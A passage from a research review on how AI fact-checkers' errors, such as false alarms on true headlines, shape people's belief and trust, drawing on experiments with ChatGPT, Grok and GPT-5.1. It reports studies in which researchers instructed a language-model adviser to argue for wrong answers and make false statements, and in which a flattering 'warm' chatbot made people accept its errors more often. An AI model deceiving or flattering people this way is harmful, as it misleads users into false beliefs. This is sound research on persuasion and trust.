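| **Participants who fully reversed their view** | 34.4% | 22.1% |

The strongest warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, and a milder one without the picture made it 23% less persuasive. The strongest warning's effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. People who had read it wrote more to ChatGPT and argued back more, but afterwards they were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Accusations of bias could therefore lead people to ask for fewer corrections, as well as making each correction less effective.

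These results fit the prediction that a correction still works on people who distrust its source, but less well. The remaining effect, 72% of the original, was larger than the effect among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers in Martel and Rand's experiments, probably because a message read minutes earlier creates less distrust than people build up over years. DiGiuseppe and Robison also told one group that ChatGPT had biases in no particular political direction. That group changed their minds significantly more than people who were told it was biased against their own party, so the direction of a suspected bias matters. But they didn't tell any group that ChatGPT was poor at economics, so the experiment can't show whether people resist a biased assistant more than an ignorant one.

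### An AI without a record of mistakes

In most of these experiments, people received a single accurate correction or conversation from an AI that they had not seen make a mistake in the study. Some researchers took steps in advance to ensure accuracy. Rani and colleagues tested their system on 55 news items and removed the six it misjudged, so participants discussed only items it had got right. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to stay truthful. These decisions made sense in studies of persuasion and avoided misleading participants. But everyday assistants also raise false alarms, and few of these experiments could show whether an accurate correction works as well on someone who remembers an inaccurate one.

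That could matter, judging by the running tally. One error lowered the new user's estimate from 90% to 82%, but an accurate correction instead would have raised it only to 91%, and only if she found out that it was accurate. Repeated errors would lower it further. Experiments with a single accurate correction therefore mainly measure the trust people already had, much of which they may have formed before the assistant ever gave them a wrong answer.

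## What a wrong AI correction does to belief

A person who accepts an assistant's accurate corrections will probably accept some of its mistaken ones too. If Ana believes a true message saying that the buses are free, and the assistant tells her it is a hoax, she may give up that belief as readily as she would a false one. This harms her even if she still trusts the assistant, and she may never find out about the error.

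### An early ChatGPT and 40 headlines

DeVerna and colleagues measured this harm in a preregistered experiment, with the plan and predictions published in advance. *PNAS* published the results in December 2024, but the study used ChatGPT 3.5 as it stood in March 2023. The researchers recruited 2,159 Americans who matched the US population on gender, age, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 real political headlines with their pictures. Half the headlines were true, and half favoured Democrats while the other half favoured Republicans. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

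Within each half, a control group saw only the headlines. A second group also saw ChatGPT's fact-check below each one, and a third could click a button to reveal it. A fourth group saw human-written fact-checks. The researchers added this group a year later, at the request of the journal's reviewers.

The researchers got ChatGPT's fact-checks by telling it they had seen a claim that day and asking whether the claim was likely to be true. They then sorted its answers.

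| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 true headlines** | 3 (15%) | 13 (65%) | 4 (20%) |
| **20 false headlines** | 0 | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |

The researchers measured discernment as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Among people who always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower than in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who could choose whether to see them, it hardly changed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points. They also improved discernment in sharing, by 9 points, while ChatGPT's did not change it significantly.

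ChatGPT's fact-checks significantly changed belief in only two cases, both in the wrong direction. When ChatGPT labeled a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by about 13 points. When it gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, belief rose by 9 points. The one clear benefit was in sharing, where people became 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed.

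### Why catching 90% of false headlines didn't help

Discernment depends equally on belief in true headlines and belief in false ones. ChatGPT wrongly labeled four of the 20 true headlines false, which lowered average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. It was undecided on two false headlines, which raised average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points. Together, these verdicts account for 3.5 of the 4.5 points of lost discernment. The 18 correct "false" verdicts could have offset this loss, but they didn't significantly reduce belief in those headlines.

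The human fact-checks barely changed belief in false headlines either. Nearly all their benefit came from raising belief in true headlines, by about 16 points. People tend to doubt true news more than they believe false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis, found that this bias was stronger when headlines came with a picture and an opening sentence, as many in the ChatGPT study did. Much of the possible improvement therefore lay in confirming true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52% because it counts an "unsure" answer as wrong.

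The experiment compared human fact-checks, which gave a clear and correct verdict on every headline, with AI fact-checks that were often undecided or wrong. Participants also weren't told that a person had written the human ones. The results therefore don't show that people respond better to human fact-checkers than to AI.

People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's answers opened slightly more than half of them. When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, belief in it was 29 points higher among those who had opened the fact-check than among those who hadn't. The fact-checks probably didn't cause this difference. People may have opened them mainly for headlines they already believed, hoping for confirmation, and then ignored the verdict. The same problem would affect any study that simply compared people who consult an assistant with people who don't.

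### A newer model with web search

The closest later test is *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026). In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated it again. The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched the web. It had to begin each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and cite fact-checking sites where possible. Its left-leaning and right-leaning versions drew on different news outlets. It was right between 80% and 91% of the time, depending on the version and the type of headline.

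The table shows the average change in trust, in points on the five-point scale.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **True headline, called true** | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| **True headline, called false** | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| **False headline, called false** | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| **False headline, called true** | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot wrongly flagged a true headline as false, belief in the headline fell about as much as it would have risen if the chatbot had confirmed it. Failing to flag a false headline did less damage, possibly because the false headlines were less believable to begin with. The experiments had no control group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from rating them again. The headlines the chatbot got wrong may also have been unusually confusing.

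Even so, the results may explain why the newer chatbot helped people and the older one didn't. If people had responded to the 2023 ChatGPT as they did in the first of these experiments, its confirmations would have raised average trust in true headlines by 0.14 points, and its false alarms would have lowered it by 0.19. The GPT-5.1 chatbot confirmed at least 80% of true headlines, so its confirmations far outweighed its false alarms. He and colleagues give three other reasons for the difference: their chatbot could search the web, their headlines were all recent, and participants could question the chatbot instead of reading a screenshot.

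When participants in the second experiment chose which version to use, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The right-leaning version was somewhat less accurate, correctly labelling 80% to 86% of true headlines, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning version. People who choose an assistant for its politics may therefore get more wrong or undecided verdicts without realising it.

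### When the assistant isn't sure

An undecided verdict can also mislead. In the 2023 experiment, it made people more likely to believe false headlines. In the newer experiments, "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines by about half a point or more. It also lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in the first of these, about two-thirds as much as a false alarm did, but in the second, trust in true headlines rose slightly.

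The wording may explain part of the conflict. Early ChatGPT often answered that a claim was possible but that it had no information about it, which a reader could take as mild support. A verdict of "unverifiable" after a web search sounds more like a warning. The 2023 result is also fragile because it depends on only two false headlines.

How an undecided verdict should affect belief depends on the reason for it. If Ana's assistant can't search and has no information about her city's buses, she should stay 70% confident. If it has searched the bus company's website and found no announcement, she should become more doubtful, because a real offer would probably be announced there.

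Of the 15 headlines on which the early ChatGPT expressed uncertainty, 13 were true, so a reader who knew this pattern should have taken its uncertainty as a sign that a headline was true. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the true headlines were more recent and so less likely to be in its training data. Few readers could have known about the pattern, and a model with web search may express uncertainty about quite different claims.

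### Convincing explanations

An assistant's explanation can help people judge a claim, but it can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Like the headline experiment, the study used the ChatGPT of 2023. Each participant judged 20 claims about facts on Wikipedia. Half the claims were false, and all were written by people to be hard to judge.

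Participants who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Those who read ChatGPT's explanations were right 74% of the time and took about a minute per claim. Those who read relevant passages from Wikipedia did about as well, at 73%, but took two and a half minutes. On average, then, the explanations saved time without reducing accuracy, but the results differed when the researchers separated the claims ChatGPT had judged correctly from those it had judged wrongly. The table shows participants' accuracy on each group.

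| What participants saw | Claims ChatGPT judged correctly | Claims ChatGPT judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim only** | 61% | 49% |
| **Wikipedia passages** | 79% | 54% |
| **ChatGPT's explanation** | 87% | 35% |
| **Passages and explanation** | 87% | 43% |
| **ChatGPT's arguments for and against** | 73% | 56% |

People who were given a wrong explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they seem not to have noticed the errors. Many said that an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic.

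Seeing arguments for both sides protected people from ChatGPT's errors but made them less accurate when it was right. Each group had only 16 people, so the measured accuracy rates are uncertain. If they are accurate, reading explanations beats reading the passages only when the assistant is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, close to that threshold, so the two methods came out nearly equal. If it were right on 95%, people reading explanations would be right about 84% of the time and people reading passages about 78%.

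When people recognized that an explanation was wrong, it was often because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a true claim about where the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave evidence that supported the claim. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often. If so, their remaining errors will be harder to spot from the explanation alone.

People who trust chatbots more are more likely to be misled by their errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), trust in chatbots made people more accurate when the chatbot's first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

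*People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments in which 1,313 people relied on warning labels on news headlines even when the labels were mistaken. Horne and Nevo argue that this habit is reasonable because people are used to human-made labels that are mostly correct. The habit becomes risky if people carry it over to an AI that is wrong more often.

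### Tainted truth

People come to doubt accurate information when someone wrongly warns them about it. Psychologists call this the *tainted truth effect*. Research on the effect grew out of work on eyewitness memory. In a typical experiment, people watch an event and read an accurate account of it. Researchers then warn some of them that the account contained errors. The warning makes them recognise fewer of the details they saw, because they distrust the account that would have refreshed their memory.

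When researchers repeated the experiment with speeches from the US Congress and a news article about them, the unfounded warning lowered recognition of one set of facts by about eight percentage points. Its effects on other facts were smaller and could have been due to chance. Readers who received the warning still remembered more than people who read only a vague article, so the warning removed only part of the benefit of accurate news.

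The warning also made the article seem less credible. A false alarm can therefore reduce trust in an honest source as well as weaken the belief in question. If an assistant wrongly tells Ana that the bus company's announcement is fake, she may also doubt the company's next announcement. The damage might be smaller with an assistant, because its corrections usually identify a specific claim. Readers in the experiment were told only that some of the information was inaccurate, so they had to guess which parts to reject.

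### How often people ask about true claims

False alarms matter in practice because people often ask about true claims. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok gave a plain verdict on 19,042 questioned posts and judged 51.4% of them true. That share varied only modestly by topic, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science, climate and the environment. If these verdicts are roughly right, the even mix of true and false headlines in the 2023 experiment resembles what people ask about.

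The figures record Grok's verdicts, some of which were wrong. A language model classified Grok's replies by verdict, and two human coders checked 100 of them. When the model and a human coder both identified a clear verdict, they agreed at least 96% of the time. This shows that the model classified the replies correctly, but not that Grok was right. The comparison with Perplexity suggests that about one in five posts that Grok called false were true. At that rate, Grok rejected roughly 1,900 true posts in the sample, which covered a tenth of such queries over two months.

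People who question a true post often already doubt it, and an AI reply that wrongly calls it false gives them a reason to reject it. Other users can't easily correct the error with a Community Note, since X doesn't display notes that confirm a post. Only 30.4% of Grok's replies point to a source, so readers also have little help in finding the mistake. In the experiment with crowdworkers, some participants saw both Wikipedia passages and a wrong explanation. Those who still judged the claim correctly had mostly relied on the passages.

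Wack and Warren didn't observe whether people believed Grok's answers, so their data show that false alarms have many opportunities to do harm, but not how many beliefs they changed. People who tag Grok under a stranger's post may also respond differently from paid participants who must read a fact-check.

### How much better models would help

Much of this harm should shrink as models improve. The early ChatGPT confirmed 15% of true headlines, while a newer model with web search confirmed at least 80%. In the newer experiments, accurate verdicts were common enough to outweigh the wrong ones.

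But each remaining error may do more damage, because people have good reason to trust a more accurate assistant. By Bayes' rule, when an assistant wrongly calls a true claim false, Ana's belief in the claim should fall from 70% to 21% if the assistant is 90% accurate, a loss of 49 points, and to 2% if it is 99% accurate, a loss of 68. Over 100 true claims, however, the first assistant would make ten such errors, lowering belief by 490 points in total, and the second would make one, lowering it by 68. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the total harm by about 86%, even though it increases the harm to the person who gets the one wrong answer.

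This calculation assumes that trust rises only as far as accuracy does. If Ana treats a 90% accurate assistant as if it were 99% accurate, she loses 680 points to its ten false alarms, more than she would lose if she judged its accuracy correctly. This is most likely with breaking news, where she may apply the trust the assistant earned on older, easier questions. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that chatbots could do worse on breaking news than in its study, because most of the claims it tested were older.

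## Whether people notice an assistant's errors and trust it less afterwards

Suppose an assistant tells Ana that the buses are free, and a ticket inspector then fines her. A week later she asks it about a rumour that the library is closing, and it correctly says the rumour is false. The earlier mistake can affect whether she believes this answer only if she knows it was a mistake and holds it against the assistant on a new question. Many people never learn of the error, and some who do still follow the assistant's next answer.

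Most studies can't separate noticing an assistant's errors from trusting it less. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to AI advisers that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's service chatbot. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance. A customer may suspect an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Of the 18 studies in the review's main table, nearly all measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. When a study measures only reliance, a drop in how often people follow bad advice could mean that they noticed the errors or that they became warier of all the advice.

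### Who checks an answer

*The Decision to Verify* examined what people did when they could easily check a chatbot's answers. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, with links. A button on the page opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the sites people visited.

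Eighty-two people visited sites other than AI tools on all six questions, 63 never did, and only 54 checked some answers but not others. People were about as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one, so checking seems to have been mostly a habit. Those who trusted chatbots less checked more, which fits the assumption in Trattner's simulations. But the researchers measured trust at the end, so some people may have reported low trust because they had checked and found mistakes.

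Checking didn't reliably expose the errors either. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict more accurate answers, but consulting another AI tool did. The researchers had picked wrong answers that were common in search results, so a search could easily lead to the same mistake, and someone who found it there would have counted the chatbot's wrong answer as correct.

Half the participants used a warm version of the chatbot, which included emojis and called each question amazing. The warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with its wrong answers, though the estimate is imprecise. It had no detectable effect on whether they checked its answers.

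People seem to check AI output less outside experiments. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified what an AI had told them. They also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. These figures are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI output, but they suggest that many errors go unnoticed.

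### Four wrong answers in a row

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people's reliance on an assistant changes with its record, and whether they need others to point out its mistakes. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence from 0% (no idea) to 100%. They then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation.

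The adviser was usually a language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant in two of the four, even in the group where it was always wrong. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

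Experiment 1 used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 123 psychology students, who saw the correct answer after each conversation. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who received no such feedback. The table shows the share who switched in the last conversation.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Experiment 1, with feedback | Experiment 2, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Always right** | 95% | 90% |
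| **Right half the time** | 80% | 88% |
| **Always wrong** | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no difference to how much people followed it. The researchers had expected people to pick up indirect signs of unreliability, such as weak arguments, and become more cautious. With feedback, people followed the bad adviser much less than the good one.

Still, 61% is surprisingly high for an adviser that had just been wrong four times. The main reason is that participants were less sure of their own answer in the fifth conversation. The first four conversations were about answers they had felt very sure of, with an average confidence of 91%, while the fifth, in Experiment 1, was about one of their least confident answers, with an average of 21%. In the fourth conversation, the same adviser had persuaded only 35% of the people who disagreed with it. They had not regained trust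 in it by the fifth, but they had less reason to stick to their own answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Following the adviser may even have been reasonable for someone who began with a high opinion of it. The new user from the running tally expects an assistant to be right 90% of the time and gives that expectation the weight of ten verdicts. After four errors, her estimate is 9/14, or 64%. If her confidence in her own answer is 21% on the researchers' scale, she gives it about a 60% chance of being right. When the adviser contradicts her, she should then think its answer slightly more likely than hers, at 54%. But if her initial opinion had the weight of only two verdicts, her estimate would fall to 30%, and she should treat the adviser's disagreement as evidence that she was right. The experiment can't show which of these two users the participants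 resembled.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, so the groups should not have differed in other ways, as the earlier ones might have. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always recommended the wrong answer. Half the students discussed the question with the adviser, as before, and the rest saw only a single line from "the LLM Assistant" naming its recommended answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

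| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation, adviser always right before** | 67% | 38% |
| **Conversation, adviser always wrong before** | 21% | 48% |
| **One-line hint, always right before** | 25% | 19% |
| **One-line hint, always wrong before** | 6% | 16% |

In conversations without feedback, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 48% of participants and the always-right one 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. With feedback, people learned to resist the always-wrong adviser. But when the adviser that had been right then gave a wrong answer, it persuaded two-thirds of participants to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of. An assistant's next error does more harm when people know it has been accurate, as Bayes' rule also implies.

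The feedback had also shown these participants that two of the four answers they had felt sure of were wrong, so they had good reason to doubt their own confidence and weren't simply gullible. Someone who checks claims with an assistant learns how often she is wrong as well as how often the assistant is, and may come to rely on the assistant more because of her own mistakes.

The adviser's record mattered for both hints and conversations. However, after four exposed errors, an adviser that could argue its case still persuaded 21% of people, while a bare hint persuaded 6%. If the same is true of fact-checks, an assistant with a bad reputation will persuade more people by explaining a correction than by just labelling a claim "false".

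### Spotting an error without drawing the lesson

People in these experiments sometimes recognised bad advice on their own. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when students who got no feedback disagreed with the adviser, it persuaded 81% of them if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet in the last conversation, they were about as likely to follow an adviser that had always been wrong as one that had always been right.

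Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, if an assistant gets a detail of Ana's own street wrong, she might ignore the answer because she lives there, but still believe whatever it says about a town she has never visited.

Some people formed an opinion of the adviser but didn't act on it. In Experiment 2, participants rated how often the adviser had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the always-right adviser 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, but followed both equally. In Experiment 1, participants with the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still took its advice in the last conversation. Surveys of trust in an assistant may therefore overstate how carefully people treat its answers.

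Inconsistent outputs can reduce people's trust in an AI even when nobody supplies the right answer. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people several tools for checking statistical claims in an article, including an automatic AI check, an AI chat, a data table and a chart builder. Their trust in AI grew when the tools agreed and fell when the AI's outputs were inconsistent. The study was small and exploratory, and it gave people several results to compare, which most users don't have.

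Even people who know that an assistant was wrong may not know why. In Experiment 1, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had made honest errors and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead them. For the always-wrong adviser, the average ratings were almost the same (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had instructed it to mislead. This complicates the prediction that errors that look like bias will do more damage than errors that look like ignorance. If an answer doesn't show why the assistant got it wrong, people may judge the cause by what they already think of the assistant's owner.

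### Algorithm aversion

The results without feedback suggest that people forgive an assistant far too easily, but older research found the reverse. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which a statistical model made better forecasts than people did but was sometimes wrong. Some participants first saw how the model's forecasts turned out. All participants then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative.

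Later studies have disagreed about how general this is. In 2019 Logg and colleagues described "algorithm appreciation", in which people give the same advice more weight when told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested directly whether people overreact to an AI's results. In the study, 240 American adults did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In each round, they answered for themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants always saw the correct answer afterwards and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

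The researchers used the same kind of tally as Ana's to work out how much the estimates should have moved. They set the weight of each person's starting opinion by asking how one right or wrong answer would change it. The participants' estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the tally's. An error that should lower someone's estimate from 90% to 82% would lower it to about 86%.

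This is evidence against a general overreaction to errors. But the figure combines people's responses to errors and to successes, so people may still have given errors more weight than successes, as most of Guo and Yang's participants did with simulated drones. Slow revision can also leave people with too little trust. Someone who starts out suspicious of an accurate assistant will need many more correct answers to change her mind than the tally implies.

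Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues compared AI with human advisers. The 263 decision-makers, American adults recruited online, consulted either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. Across all five conversations, their final answers matched the adviser's 83% of the time when the adviser was AI and 65% when it was human. These figures include conversations in which the decision-maker and adviser agreed from the start. The table shows the share who switched in the last conversation, where the adviser always disagreed.

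| Adviser's record | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **Always right** | 90% | 51% |
| **Right half the time** | 55% | 45% |

The AI adviser lost 35 points after making two errors in four conversations, while the human adviser lost six, which could be due to chance. On this measure people judged the AI more strictly, as algorithm aversion would predict. But the AI that made two errors was still about as persuasive as the human who made none.

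The 55% figure is not obviously too low, either. Participants had learned that the AI and their own confident answers were each right half the time, so they had no good reason to prefer either, and they split almost evenly. They would have shown algorithm aversion only if they had abandoned an adviser that was more accurate than they were.

The gap between 83% and 65% is also weaker evidence about attitudes to AI than it seems. The researchers described every adviser neutrally. Most people who had talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI, but about half of those who had talked to a human also thought their adviser was an AI. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the question. When they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. A professional fact-checker with time to prepare would probably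 have done better.

### What users say about their trust

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about hallucinations they had encountered in everyday use. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and used mostly open-ended questions. Of the 187 participants who used language models, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor loss and 31% a large one.

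Only 68% of respondents said they had ever experienced a hallucination, while 18% said they hadn't and 14% were unsure. So the roughly half of respondents who reported no change in trust may include people who had never noticed an error. If everyone answered both questions, between 25% and 72% of those who said they had experienced a hallucination kept their trust. The figure would be 25% if everyone else reported no change, and 72% if everyone else reported a loss.

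People in the last group could report a loss of trust because the survey contained an example of a hallucination. Two participants who hadn't known about the problem seem to have lost trust when they saw the example. One wrote: "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." In Hey and colleagues' experiment with human correctors, learning about a corrector's bad record after a correction made no difference to how well the correction had worked. She may therefore feel insecure about old answers while still believing most of them.

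Some participants whose trust was unchanged said they had been sceptical from the beginning, so a hallucination only confirmed what they expected. Others adjusted their trust to what was at stake. One trusted the information fully if a mistake wouldn't matter, but only 70–80% if the answer had to be right. People who say they trust the assistant less when more is at stake may mean that they check its answers more carefully. This makes sense even though the assistant's accuracy doesn't depend on how important the question is to the person asking.

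### From one topic or assistant to another

Ana's fine was about buses, but her next question is about a library. Biswas and colleagues measured how much people's opinion of an AI on one task affects their expectations on the next. For every ten points higher that participants rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. If a series of grammar mistakes lowered Ana's estimate by 30 points, she would therefore expect the same AI to be about nine to 13 points worse at planning a trip.

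The researchers seem too strict in treating any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. Participants knew they were dealing with the same AI, and a system that makes errors on one task may also make them on another. They couldn't know in advance that the experimenters had fixed its accuracy separately for each task. For someone with no experience of the new topic, carrying over about a third of the change may be a sensible guess.

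Judging an assistant on one topic by its record on another becomes a problem when people could tell that the record doesn't apply, for instance when they trust it on breaking news because it has been reliable on old myths. Conversely, someone who has watched an assistant misjudge a war video may doubt it about vaccines, even though professional fact-checkers have published plenty of evidence on vaccines for it to find.

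Distrust can also spread to other companies' systems. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites research by Longoni and colleagues in which one AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than one person's failure lowered their opinion of other people. Biswas and colleagues describe a study by Richardson and colleagues in which people who had used one poorly performing algorithm became less willing to use other, unrelated ones. A mistake by Grok could make a user doubt a correction from Gemini.

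Distrusting every assistant because one made a mistake is partly reasonable, since assistants do share mistakes, as they did over the false story of Chinese cargo planes. But the guessing rates that Artificial Analysis measured in October and November 2026 ranged from 4% to 59%. A user who trusts all assistants equally will trust the careful ones too little and the careless ones too much. Companies would also have less reason to build careful assistants, because a company that reduced its own errors would still lose trust over its competitors' errors.

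### Little credit for catching a mistake

If errors reduce trust, visible successes might restore it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested whether an AI gains trust by catching a human expert's mistake. Their 157 participants each played a student choosing courses with a human adviser's help. In some versions, nothing went wrong. In others, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser didn't notice. Either the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, or an AI flagged it, automatically or at the adviser's request. Every version ended with a correct schedule.

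Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to return. The 109 people whose version included an AI also rated the AI. Those who had seen it catch the mistake trusted it no more than those who had seen a session without a mistake. Whether the AI had stepped in by itself or waited for the adviser to ask also made no significant difference.

Kim and colleagues think participants held the human responsible for the outcome and so gave the AI no credit. A simpler possible explanation is that one success shouldn't raise trust much if it was already high. In the running tally, a correct verdict raises the new user's estimate only from 90% to 91%, a change too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The AI in the study also never made a mistake, so the experiment can't directly compare the trust gained from a success with the trust lost from an error.

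In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, the same team (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) then asked 166 people to imagine they were patients having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. Participants watched a technician who worked alone, with an AI that monitored the scan, or with an AI that the technician could consult. When the researchers combined these results with the earlier ones, they again found that mistakes lowered ratings of the human expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI, and the higher stakes did not change this pattern.

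Neither experiment found that people trusted the AI less because it made a correction. This is slight evidence against the prediction that correcting people reduces their trust in an assistant, as it did with journalists. But participants had no attachment to an invalid course or a poor scan, and the AI was mostly exposing somebody else's mistake. If Grok tells Ana that her neighbour's message is a hoax, she may think less of the neighbour and no differently of Grok, but the neighbour may react quite differently.

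Jones and colleagues also found that people's trust in AI advisers was high from the start, so it had little room to grow. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before the AI had a track record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, but the planned test found no significant rise. An unplanned comparison that better balanced true and false claims did find a significant rise, from 74% to 90%. An AI adviser can therefore gain some trust by being right, at least if people learn that it was right.

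### Too much trust or too little

Much of the conflict between these results can be explained by whether participants found out about the errors. In the 2015 forecasting experiments, people saw the model's mistakes before choosing, and they turned away from it. In Experiments 1 and 3, the students who saw the correct answers also learned to resist a bad adviser, while those who didn't see them kept following it. Someone who never learns any outcomes has no evidence for changing their trust, so it stays at its starting level, which seems to be high for most people.

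The visibility formula implies that people can misjudge an assistant's reliability even when they get some feedback. Those who use it privately and rarely check its answers will tend to trust it too much, while those who know it mainly from screenshots of its worst answers will tend to trust it too little. Averaging the two groups' survey responses would hide these errors because they partly offset each other.

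False alarms and misses should also affect trust differently. Someone who is fined because an assistant missed a false claim learns of the error, like participants in the experiments with feedback. False alarms often go unnoticed, as errors did in the experiments without feedback. People may therefore learn to be careful when an assistant says a claim is true, but still trust it too much when it says a claim is false.

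Feedback alone doesn't explain the difference between these results. Biswas and colleagues' participants saw every outcome and still revised their opinions too slowly, whereas people who saw the outcomes in the forecasting experiments gave up on the model too quickly. The choices people faced may account for some of this. Participants in the forecasting experiments could turn to a human forecaster and perhaps hope for perfect forecasts, but a student with little confidence in her own answer to an obscure physics question has nothing better than the adviser. The forecasting model also gave only numbers, while a language model can give arguments. In Experiment 3, an adviser that gave arguments kept more of its influence after errors than one that only named an answer.

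Feedback in real life is also less clear than a correct answer on a screen. Ana might hear about an error from a newspaper, a rival assistant or a neighbour who dislikes AI, and she has to decide whether to believe them. The source may not always matter much. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), belief in a chatbot's false statement fell about equally whether the chatbot, an expert or a webpage corrected it. The source could matter far more for political claims, where people distrust each other's sources.

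### The experiment that is missing

A literature search found no experiment that shows people an AI fact-checker's error and then measures how much its next correction changes their beliefs. The experiments by Jones and colleagues come closest, but they used quiz questions that few people care about and an adviser that argued for whatever answer it was given. Fact-checks may work differently because they often contain evidence that readers can judge for themselves, which should make the source's record less important. But the record could matter more when someone wants to keep a political belief and uses an old mistake as an excuse to dismiss a new correction.

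Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment in which everyone sees several verdicts from the same assistant and learns which were right. One group would see only accurate verdicts, a second would see a false alarm among them, and a third would see a miss. All three groups would then receive the same accurate correction of a new false claim, and the researchers would measure how much belief in that claim fell. Adding a true claim that the assistant confirms would show whether people had become more careful or were just ignoring the assistant.

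Bayes' rule gives a rough size for the effect to look for. Suppose participants start out 70% sure of the false claim and think the assistant is right 90% of the time, again with the weight of ten verdicts. If they have seen no errors, the correction should lower their belief in the claim to about 21%. If they have seen one error and fully revise their opinion of the assistant, to 82%, the correction should lower their belief to 34%. If they revise only half as far, as Biswas and colleagues' participants did, their belief should fall to about 28%. Seeing one error should therefore leave belief in the claim 7 to 13 points higher. If people's ratings typically vary by about 30 points, around 300 participants in each group would be enough to detect even the smaller difference.

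## What happens when the source admits its error

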